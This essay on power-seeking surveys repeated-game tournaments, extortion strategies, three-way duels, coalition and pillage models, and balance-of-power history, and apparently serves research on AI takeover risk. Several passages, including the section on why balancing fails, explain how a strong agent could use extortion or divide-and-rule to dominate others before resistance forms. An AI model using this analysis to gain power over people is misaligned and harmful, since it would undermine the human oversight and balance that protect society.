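The political scientist Robert Axelrod compared strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by having computer programs play each other. Experts submitted 14 programs to the first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit for tat won with an average of 504. According to the full results in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, the top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

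Tit for tat won again in a second tournament with 63 programs, which were not told how long each match would last. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and reran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in 63% of the runs, helped by the fact that most of the entrants were cooperative. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, several other entries overtook it, and in a field of 272 programs it did not make the top 16. Most of the top programs in that larger field had been trained by computer to score well. They cooperated with one another and seemed to exploit weaker opponents. Grabbing seems to have done badly against programs that retaliated, and the best programs seem to have learned to identify those that would not retaliate.

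Rapoport and colleagues object that Axelrod's scoring rule favoured tit for tat. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent, and it comes last in the first tournament if programs are ranked by matches won. When they regrouped the same programs into two-stage contests in every possible way, tit for tat won only 11% of the contests, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies. The program that always defects beat its opponent in 93% of its matches but finished 203rd on points, while tit for tat won no matches and finished 69th. A power-seeking agent that wants resources for some further goal would therefore do badly by always defecting, but one that only wants to come out ahead of whoever it is dealing with would succeed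 nearly every time.

None of these tournaments tested impatience. In the second, Axelrod announced a 0.346% chance of the match ending after each move, equivalent to a δ of about 0.997. The programs' success is therefore weak evidence about which strategies would suit an agent with δ = 0.3.

### What people do when the future shrinks

In the laboratory, experimenters can set the horizon directly. After each round, the pair plays on with a known probability, which takes the place of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants, and estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game equivalent to the one above but with a temptation of 4 instead of 5. The threshold for deterrence in that game is 0.33.

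| Experience | Chance of another round 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to the horizon. With practice, they learned to grab when the game would probably end immediately and to hold back when it would probably go on. Because the experimenters set the horizon, this is fairly direct evidence that a short horizon causes grabbing. It does not show that naturally impatient people behave the same way.

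Many people defected even when the threshold was passed. Overall, by the fifteenth game, 53% cooperated in the opening round where retaliation could in theory sustain cooperation, and 17% where it could not. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute this shortfall largely to uncertainty about the other player, because someone who cooperates with a determined grabber gets the worst payoff. If the other player will either retaliate permanently or always defect, then with the original payoffs and δ = 0.55, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of facing the retaliator is at least 69%. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance is enough. Cooperation rates were high only in games where a small chance of facing a retaliator was enough to make cooperating worthwhile. So some people grab because they expect the other side to grab first, even though both have horizons long enough for peace.

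The threat of retaliation was real. In 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers identified people's strategies, three strategies accounted for the majority: always defecting, retaliating permanently and tit for tat.

### What retaliation requires

Retaliation requires someone to notice the grab and know who did it. In one model that Ivaldi and colleagues discuss, a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival cheated or demand vanished. If demand vanishes with probability µ, the discount factor needed to sustain the high price rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1−µ), and once µ reaches one half, no amount of patience is enough.

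The victim also needs the means to punish and a reason to use them. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing is easy because defecting is the best reply to a defector. In other situations, punishing can hurt the punisher more than the offender, and a threat that the victim would not want to carry out deters only those who believe it. A victim too weak to punish alone may find allies.

Retaliation also requires further dealings with the agent who seized power. An agent who targets a new stranger each time escapes retaliation unless others find out. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasizes that cooperation in large populations depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which punishments they can use.

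Finally, the victim has to survive the grab in a state to respond. The repeated prisoner's dilemma takes this for granted, since both players start every round equally strong whatever happened before. Suppose instead that a grab has a probability w of leaving the victim so weak that the grabber can take 5 in every later round, and otherwise provokes permanent retaliation. The condition for deterrence is then

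δ ≥ 0.5/(1−w).

With w = 0.2 the threshold for δ is 0.63, and with w = 0.4 it is 0.83. Once w reaches one half, retaliation deters no agent with δ below 1, however patient. But if the grabber depends on the victim's work, ruining the victim may leave less to take. If the grabber could then take less than 3 a round, a sufficiently patient agent would do better to cooperate, even if the victim could never retaliate.

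## Do extortion strategies win in repeated games?

An agent that openly grabs whatever it can gives its victim good reason to stop cooperating. It may do better to take most of the benefit of cooperation and leave the victim just enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a simple rule that does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who follows the rule, called an extortioner, needs to remember only the last round and gets a fixed multiple of whatever the other player gains.

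### How the rule works

With the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the extortioner enforces over a long game

own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the other player, compared with what both would get from constant defection. One rule that achieves this is as follows.

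| Last round | Extortioner's gain − 3 × other's gain | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows how far the last round left the extortioner above or below its three-to-one target. The last column is an adjustment of 1/26 of the middle column, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. The chance of cooperating can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game the adjustments must average zero, and so must the middle column. The extortioner therefore gains exactly three times as much as the other player, who can change how often each row comes up but not this average. Press and Dyson proved the result by making a certain determinant equal zero, so they called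 the wider family zero-determinant strategies. The simpler argument here comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012).

Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The victim averages 21/11, or 1.91, which is still more than the 1 from constant defection. Since their gains rise and fall together, the victim can hurt the extortioner only by hurting themselves, even if they remember more of the past rounds than the extortioner does.

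Press and Dyson simulated victims who kept making small changes that raised their own score. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, every victim ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner 3.94 and the victim 1.59. A victim who realises that the extortioner might change its rule can instead refuse to cooperate until the extortioner settles for less. This resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. But refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its rule and no longer monitors the game.

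How much an extortioner can demand also depends on what the victim could get elsewhere. A victim who could earn 2.5 a round with someone else would leave unless χ were at most about 1.56, which would limit the extortioner to 3.33 a round. If victims could easily find partners who always cooperated fairly, extortion would earn nothing extra.

Extortion suits patient players better than short-sighted ones. The victim must first cooperate while the extortioner defects, and is rewarded only later. If the game starts from mutual defection, a victim with δ below about 0.63 does best never to cooperate with the extortioner in the table, who then gains nothing. The extortioner must be patient too. Once the victim always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting, and Hilbe and colleagues point out that extortioners would be tempted to do so. The victim would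 then have no reason to keep cooperating, so an extortioner that looked only a step or two ahead would destroy an arrangement from which a more patient one could profit indefinitely.

### Extortioners among their own kind

Two extortioners do badly together. If each one's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so each gets 1 a round, while two cooperators would get 3 each. This is collective self-defeat in Parfit's sense. Unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, however, either extortioner could do better by changing its strategy alone. Giving in would raise its own payoff from 1 to 1.91, although the other would then get 3.73. Giving in is therefore better for an extortioner that cares about its total payoff, but not for one that cares only about not falling behind.

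This weakness matters most when players copy whichever strategies earn the most, as they do in evolutionary models. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often and earn less. Suppose a population contains only extortioners with χ = 3 and players who always cooperate. Extortioners earn more than cooperators until they make up four ninths of the population, and less beyond that, so their share settles there. Everyone then averages 2.52, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. This mixture would not last if other strategies could enter, since a player who always defected would average 3.22.

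In very small populations, extortion can persist because beating one's neighbours matters more than earning a lot. For example, if a single full cooperator plays among extortioners with χ = 3, the cooperator gains 0.91 in every match. Each extortioner gains 2.73 in its match with the cooperator and nothing in its matches with other extortioners. In a population of three, the extortioners gain more on average than the cooperator. In a population of four, everyone gains the same on average, and in any larger one the cooperator gains the most. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated a wider range of strategies, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten.

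Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies tend to replace extortionate ones. A generous player cooperates fully with other cooperators and bears the larger share of the loss when a match falls short of full cooperation. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all began as extortioners, and on average the populations moved towards generosity. In a large population, generous players can bear up to about twice the other player's loss before rivals can gain an advantage over them, at least if differences in payoff only weakly affect who gets copied. When new players could use any strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the generous strategies within this limit as chance would predict.

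Extortion can still help cooperation get started. A lone cooperator among constant defectors does worse than they do. An extortioner does no worse than the defectors, so extortioners can become common by chance, and other players then do better by cooperating with them. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* by excluding strategies close to extortion from their simulations. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation. Cooperation can also break down, because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance in a generous population, and defectors can then exploit them.

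Extortioners would avoid hurting each other if they could recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze (2012) studied recognition in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They used a relative of extortion that fixes the other player's average score, in this case at 2. They first matched it, without recognition, against win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The score-fixers won every match by 2.46 to 2 but died out, because their rivals earned 3 with each other. When the score-fixers were able to recognise and cooperate with each other, they could drive out constant defectors if they started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learned to recognise and cooperate with each other, the score-fixers needed over 69%. Adami and Hintze therefore expect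 the advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

The tournament of 204 strategies run by Knight and colleagues suggests that the success of extortion depends heavily on the opponent. Three extortion programs beat their opponents in 85% to 87% of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd on points. They averaged about 1.8 points a round, compared with 2.6 for tit for tat, and both players defected in about two thirds of their rounds. The top scorers extorted only weaker programs, much as the top scorers did in the enlarged rerun of Axelrod's second tournament.

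### When one side adapts more slowly

Extortioners don't have to meet each other if they and their victims belong to separate groups, such as rulers and subjects or sellers and buyers. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled this with hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When both groups adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they did better at first, but the hosts eventually became the extortioners and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. This happened because the microbes kept changing in whatever way paid off soonest, and against hosts that hardly changed, that meant cooperating more and more.

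This result assumes that the victims respond only to their own payoffs. People often don't.

### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they had. The game used the usual payoffs, with each point worth ten cents. The program played an extortionate strategy against half the students and a generous one against the other half. Against either strategy, a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

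The extortioners outscored their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner (χ = 3) made 19.2 cents a round, about half of what it would have made from a full cooperator, while its opponents made about 13. The milder extortioner made 20.8 cents, and the two generous programs made 23.5 and 23.7. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of the other students. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner, the program earned 2.9 cents less a round and the student earned 1.1 cents less.

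The students may have refused because they resented the unfair split, or they may not have had time to work out that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations with 256 students in China (*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 2016). They used the χ = 3 extortioner and the more generous of the two generous programs, varied the length of the game, and told only some of the students that their opponent was a computer. The table shows which program earned more.

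| What students knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent was a computer | No significant difference | Extortioner |
| Only that the opponent was "fixed" | Generous program | Generous program |

In the long games against a known computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. By the last 60 rounds, the extortioner was averaging 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Students who did not know they were facing a computer cooperated less over time with the extortioner, even over 500 rounds. People apparently gave in when they had enough experience and had no reason to think that a person was treating them unfairly or might change course if they resisted. Wang and colleagues suggest that large firms and state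 institutions with rigid policies may be in a similar position to the computer, and that people facing such an extortioner cannot escape unless they can leave the game.

### Replacing partners and rewarding winners

Extortion also worked better between people when one side could replace the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student played separate games with two others for 60 rounds. In some groups, this central player could swap one partner for an idle fourth student every ten rounds. The researchers counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperating the better choice for those partners. Only 1 of 17 central players extorted their partners when they could not replace anyone, compared with 13 of 29 when they could.

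Among central players who could replace their partners, extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round from each game and the others earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1. Students chose for themselves whether to extort, so some of the difference may reflect luck with partners. But the researchers assigned the power to replace partners, and it raised central players' average earnings from 20.7 to 24.3 cents without significantly changing what their partners earned. A partner who resisted extortion risked sitting out the next ten rounds and earning nothing. Few partners resisted, and the central players usually replaced those who did.

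Without such an advantage, attempts to extort often fail. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

An agent may still choose extortion if it values winning more than the total it earns. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) studied 51 pairs of students who played 49 rounds with each other. In some pairs, one student could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either student could win it. The bonus was more than the roughly €9 that the average player in these pairs earned from the game itself. Average game earnings fell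 from 23.1 cents a round without a bonus to about 19 cents with one, and the share of rounds in which both students defected rose from 24% to about 45%.

Becks and Milinski identified extortioners partly by whether they had earned 10% more than their partners, so it's no surprise that extortioners out-earned their partners. More tellingly, the extortioners made less from the game than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and out-earned those players only once the bonus was added. The extortioners' partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not respond by cooperating more. When only one student could win the bonus, extortioners cooperated less as the game went on.

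The students also rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Generous players averaged 2.0, while extortioners who had been the only player in their pair eligible for the bonus averaged 5.1. Nobody could switch partners during the game, so the only harm this dislike did to the extortioners was an occasional defection. If their partners had been free to leave, the extortioners might have lost the bonus too.

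## When do others unite against the strongest?

The victim of an extortioner has to resist alone when there are only two players, but with three or more, the weaker players can act together, and being the strongest may become dangerous. In political science, balancing means allying with others, or arming, to stop the strongest party from dominating. If others reliably balance, an agent that gains power quickly also makes enemies quickly. But forming an alliance is risky too, because the allies may turn on each other once they have won.

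### The three-way duel

Three people take turns shooting, in the order A, B, C, until only one is left. A hits with probability 1/3, B hits with probability 2/3, and C never misses. Each cares only about surviving, and anyone may miss on purpose. The economist Martin Shubik (1954) used a game of this kind, now called a truel, to ask who is best suited to survive when all act for themselves.

B and C are each other's most dangerous opponents, so they aim at each other. A does best to fire into the air and let them fight.

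- B hits C, with probability 2/3. A now has the first shot in a duel with B, and wins it with probability 3/7.
- B misses, with probability 1/3. C then kills B, and A gets one shot at C, which hits with probability 1/3.

A's chance of surviving is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63. B's is 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, and C's is 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. Futility Closet (2010), which takes the puzzle from David Silverman's book *Your Move* (1971), gives the same figures. The alternatives are worse for A.

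| A's first shot | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| At C | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| At B | 26% | 25% | 48% |

C, the best shooter, is the most likely to die, even though C has not attacked anyone. B shoots at C because of what C could do next.

The result holds even if C doesn't have to wait. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* attributes to Shubik a version in which chance decides who fires each shot. Players who hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time then survive with probabilities of 30%, 33% and 37%. Planning ahead during the fight can't improve the strongest player's chances, because they are already making the best available choice. Planning before the fight could help. If they could publicly reduce their accuracy from 80% to 50%, the 60% player would become the main target, and their own chance of surviving would rise from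 30% to 33%.

Very large differences in skill reverse the pattern. When three shooters have accuracies of 90%, 30% and 10% and fire in random order, the strongest survives 62% of the time, because the other two are too weak even when both aim at the strongest. The biologist Archetti (2011) calls the more even contests "survival of the weakest", and these contests may help explain why natural selection does not eliminate weaker competitors.

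Small changes in the rules also matter, as the game theorists Kilgour and Brams found in a 1997 article that *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises. If all three players are perfect shots, take turns and have unlimited bullets, whoever kills one opponent can then be killed by the other, so nobody wants to fire first. Kilgour and Brams suggest that thinking about a long conflict might make aggressive players warier of "quick but temporary wins".

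This peace is fragile if the players know when the game will end. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) studied players who never miss, and who want above all to survive but also prefer fewer surviving opponents. With a fixed number of rounds and no way to enforce an agreement, somebody always shoots. If there are at least two rounds and the players act simultaneously, nobody survives. With an enforceable agreement, it can be stable for all three to hold their fire when they act simultaneously.

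The two strongest players may also leave each other alone. In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the game ends without a winner if all three players hold their fire in a row. If the two better shots move before the weakest, they can both hold their fire, which forces the weakest to shoot at someone. This order allows an equilibrium in which the strongest is the most likely to survive, as well as the usual equilibrium in which the two better shots fight each other. The strongest player's danger therefore depends partly on whether the second strongest treats it as a rival or a partner.

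### Allies who cannot trust each other

Players in the basic truel can't form binding alliances. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) examines which alliances form when members can't promise not to purge each other later. Dictators face this problem in practice. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the main internal threats to non-democratic regimes.

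In the model, each person has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half the total strength of those present can permanently remove the rest. The survivors can then do the same to each other. Those who remain at the end share the benefits of power in proportion to their strength.

When only two people of unequal strength are left, the stronger can remove the weaker. Suppose three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay.

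If a newcomer with a strength of 10 joins the players with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the newcomer can't win alone, because the others have 12 between them. The newcomer could win with one or two partners, but could then remove them too, since any two of the others have at most 9. Nobody should therefore partner with the newcomer. The other three remove the newcomer instead, knowing that they will be safe from each other afterwards. If the newcomer had a strength of 13, more than the others combined, the newcomer would rule alone.

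More strength can therefore leave someone worse off. A newcomer with a strength of 2 would join the agents with strengths 3 and 4 in removing the one with strength 5, since each of them would get a larger share than in a coalition that included it. The newcomer would get 2/9 of the benefits. With a strength of 10, it would get nothing because the others would remove it, and with a strength of 13 it would get everything. An agent growing from 2 to 13 therefore risks being removed along the way, unless it makes the jump before the others can respond.

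The strongest player can also survive because the weakest players fear whoever would be strongest next. Suppose four players have strengths 2, 4, 10 and 15. The three weaker players have 16 between them, enough to remove the strongest, but the player with 10 would then remove the other two, who have only 6 between them. Those two therefore refuse to take part. Nobody will join the strongest player either, because one or two partners would have at most 14 between them and the strongest could remove them next, so all four players survive.

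These results depend on members looking ahead. If the player with 3 didn't foresee the second purge, they might help 4 remove 5, only for 4 to remove them. Caring little about the future could have the same effect. The model counts only the final outcome, but members could instead receive their share of the benefits at every step. The weakest would then get 3/12 at each step by staying in the group of three, or 3/7 for one step and nothing afterwards by joining 4 against 5. They would prefer to join the purge if their δ were below about 0.42, and their short horizon would let 4 end up ruling alone.

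### When the strong keep what they take

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a world in which the strong can rely on force indefinitely. People have a fixed ranking by strength, and anyone can take goods from anyone weaker without losing anything in the process. In one example, each person can use only one house. The strongest takes their favourite house, the second strongest takes their favourite among the rest, and so on. Nobody then prefers a weaker person's house to their own, so the arrangement is stable. It is also efficient, meaning no other arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

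Foresight makes no difference in Piccione and Rubinstein's model because, under its assumptions, taking things has no later consequences. The strong leave something for the weak only because each person can consume a limited amount. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out coalitions. If people in the house example could combine their strengths, as in the previous model, two weaker people could often evict a stronger one.

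But some kinds of power are hard to combine. The book chapter *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) includes rank, seniority and persuasiveness among the kinds of power its model can represent. Two junior employees don't become senior to their manager by joining forces. Where rules or customs give one person priority, others may have to change them before their numbers can help.

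Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) allows coalitions. In its "pillage games", any group can rob any less powerful group, without cost and with certain success. A group's power depends on its members and their wealth, so robbing others makes it easier to rob again. Jordan looks for stable sets of ways to divide the wealth. A set is stable if no group can force a move directly from one division in the set to another, but from any division outside the set, some group can force a move into it.

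For example, suppose a group's power is simply its total wealth, and three people have 50, 25 and 25. The richest could rob either of the others if the third person stayed neutral, but would then have 75 and would rob the neutral person next. If the two poorer people foresee this, they defend each other, and together they match the richest. Small changes in the split can upset this balance. If the richest had 52 and the others 24 each, the richest could rob both at once. If the richest had 40 and the others 30 each, those two could take the 40 and end up with 50 each, after which neither could rob the other.

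How safe a rich person is depends on what counts as power. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia assume that a larger group always beats a smaller one and that wealth only breaks ties, so any two people can rob any one person, however rich. At the other extreme, in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) study games in which certain powerful agents can overcome everyone else under almost any division of wealth, but a few divisions let the weaker agents defend themselves. They show that such games can have many stable sets, up to 16 with 13 players. So even if we know exactly how powerful each group is, we may not be able to tell which stable set will emerge.

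A balance of power can also keep total output lower than it could be. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, Jordan considers a transfer of land that would increase total output. The increase could in principle compensate the landowners, but once they gave up the land they would no longer have the power to insist on payment, so they block the transfer.

### Why balancing fails

Even when the others are strong enough to stop the strongest, each may prefer to leave the fighting to someone else. In the first truel, A could help B by shooting at C. This would raise B's chance of surviving from 38% to 54% and lower C's from 22% to 15%, but it would lower A's from 40% to 31%. So A stays out and benefits from B's efforts.

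Free-riding of this kind makes less sense if the others can't beat the strongest without help. Xu's *Game of the truel* (2012) examines when the worst shot, A, should fire into the air. If A hits only 10% of the time and B 30%, A does slightly better to shoot at C, the best shot, which gives A a 15.5% chance of surviving, compared with 15.1% for firing into the air. But A's help makes little difference, since C still survives 57% of the time.

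The strongest may also win over a member of the opposing alliance by offering it a larger share. Suppose the players have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The player with 3 can expect a quarter of the benefits if it joins 4 and 5. The strongest could offer it a third, and together they would have 13 against 9. The offer fails only because the strongest can't be trusted to keep it. A ruler who could make binding promises, perhaps by giving allies control of the treasury or the guards, could break up the alliance. The strongest could also break it up if its opponents were impatient. If it offered an ally all the benefits for a single step before purging it, an ally with a discount factor δ below 0.75 would accept. Narrow horizons among potential victims can therefore make it easier to seize power.

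Uncertainty also makes alliances harder to form. The players with 3, 4 and 5 can defeat someone with 10 only if all three fight. If each is 90% likely to turn up, independently of the others, the alliance succeeds only 73% of the time. Someone who doubts that the others will fight may do better to submit early, which gives the rest more reason to submit too. The players may also misjudge their opponent's strength. If they think a rival with 13 has only 10, they attack and lose, and if they make the opposite mistake, they submit to someone they could have beaten.

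A strong player can exploit these problems deliberately through divide and rule. Suppose the player with 10 can attack one person at a time while the rest stay neutral, as in a pillage game. If the attacker removes the player with 3 first, the remaining two have only 9 between them and can no longer win. Until then, the attacker needs to convince the players with 4 and 5 that they are safe. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, central players who could replace their partners had a similar advantage, because a partner who resisted risked losing their place to someone else.

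Agents with short foresight are probably worse at divide and rule than agents that plan patiently, because the strategy requires choosing victims in the right order and reassuring those whose turn has not yet come. An agent that seizes whatever is closest may alarm everyone at once, although it can still benefit if its opponents each leave the resistance to others or misjudge its strength.

### Does society resist attempts to gain power?

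People who work on AI safety disagree about how far similar defences protect society as a whole. Some hold that the world strongly resists attempts to gain power, whatever the motive. Outsiders can't easily check motives, and people who want power for selfish reasons usually claim noble ones, so it makes sense to judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it.

The main examples come from the AI safety movement, which has tried to raise money, place people in government and influence how companies release AI models. Critics have attacked it for opposing the open release of models and for relying on a few very rich donors. Some journalists have portrayed it as something like a conspiracy, and researchers in AI ethics have asked whose values AI systems will follow. A movement for faster progress and openly available AI has also emerged, partly in opposition to the safety movement.

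Others reply that some backlash comes from the burdens a movement imposes, whoever holds power. Environmental rules make polluters pay for damage they used to cause for free, so polluters would object even if the campaigners gained nothing. Likewise, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would oppose limits on it under any government. The counterargument is that campaigners' demands can still give scattered critics a common enemy and lead them to organise.

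Large foundations and trading firms are harder cases, because they gain a great deal of money and influence without provoking an effective alliance against them. Perhaps people mainly resist those who break rules or take power from others. They may also tolerate power more readily when its holders have narrow, widely accepted aims, although even charitable foundations attract suspicion and conspiracy theories.

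Separating the two explanations would require comparing movements that gain similar amounts of power but impose different burdens. The examples from AI safety don't allow this comparison, since most of the proposals would both shift power and impose burdens. They are also examples of criticism, which is much weaker than the removal the strongest player faces in the coalition model. Criticism can still make power-seeking self-defeating if a group responds by seeking more control, which provokes more opposition and makes the group more anxious to control its opponents.

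Such defences also work only against power that people recognise. When few people believed highly capable AI was possible, few had reason to fight over who would control it. An agent that gains an unfamiliar kind of power may therefore meet little resistance until it is already strong.

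## What do attempts to dominate a system of states show?

States have no authority above them to stop the strongest, so their history is a natural place to look for the alliances that the coalition models predict. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected to find such alliances everywhere, because he thought that states want to survive and so balance against any state that comes close to dominating the rest, until the threat has passed. He summarized this as "success leads to failure", which Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes as typical of this school of thought.

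Expansion may also fail even if no alliance forms to stop it. An army loses strength as it moves away from home, and conquered people need guarding, so beyond some point each new province costs more than it brings in. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Gilpin.

John Mearsheimer starts from premises similar to Waltz's but gives nearly the opposite advice. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that no state can be sure what others intend, so the safest state is the strongest one, and great powers should take as much power as they can without losing too much in the attempt. He expects other states to resist, but often late, because each hopes another will do it. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the states that started them won 39. Winning a war is much easier than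 dominating a continent, though, so the count doesn't settle the argument with Waltz. A similar dispute continues in American foreign policy. *Grand strategy* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours restraint, contrasts those who think global dominance is stable with those who think pursuing it is self-defeating.

### How often one state came to dominate

Waltz's theory grew out of modern European history, in which no state conquered all the others. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The book and its companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), cover more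 than two thousand years of politics.

To assess outcomes, the researchers classed a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, so the Roman system counts even though the Parthian Empire stayed independent. To assess behaviour, they counted an alliance as balancing only if its members aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system, so a state that joined the strongest power to take revenge on a neighbour did not count as balancing.

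In the cases studied in *The Balance of Power in World History*, one state came to dominate again and again. The book also classifies decades from a larger sample of history by the number of leading powers. A blog summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that balancing played a role only about half the time. If this rough, second-hand figure is close to right, neither dominance nor balance, which Waltz described as the normal condition, seems to be the norm.

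Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. States leave resistance to others, as in the earlier models. They also disagree about whom to resist, and an alliance against the current leader may help the next one rise. Copying a rival's reforms would help, but the nobles or officials who would lose by the reforms block them. The rising power also offers some of its opponents a share of the spoils. Other states may prey on a state in trouble instead of protecting it. According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which examines three-power systems in the eastern Mediterranean and China, when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it.

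But an expanding empire runs into peoples who previously had nothing to do with it, and some of them organise into states strong enough to stop it. Russia and the United States entered European politics from the edges in this way.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that international politics does not naturally tend toward balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) argues that a weaker theory might survive if it separates states' balancing behaviour from the result. States might often try to balance without producing a balance.

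### Land powers and sea powers

Even in Europe, the strongest state did not always face a coalition. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, found that the great powers regularly formed coalitions against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that were just as dominant at sea. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, extended the comparison over five centuries and found that as the leading sea power grew stronger relative to the rest, coalitions against it became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it.

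Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers mainly want access to markets, whereas land powers threaten to take their neighbours' territory. A sea power may also seem safer because a navy can't occupy a capital far inland. Either way, other great powers seem to respond more to the danger of losing their own land or independence than to another state's strength as such. The comparison leaves out most of the people whom sea powers conquered, because Britain took a great deal of territory in Asia and Africa, but mostly from peoples too weak to count as great powers.

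### Qin

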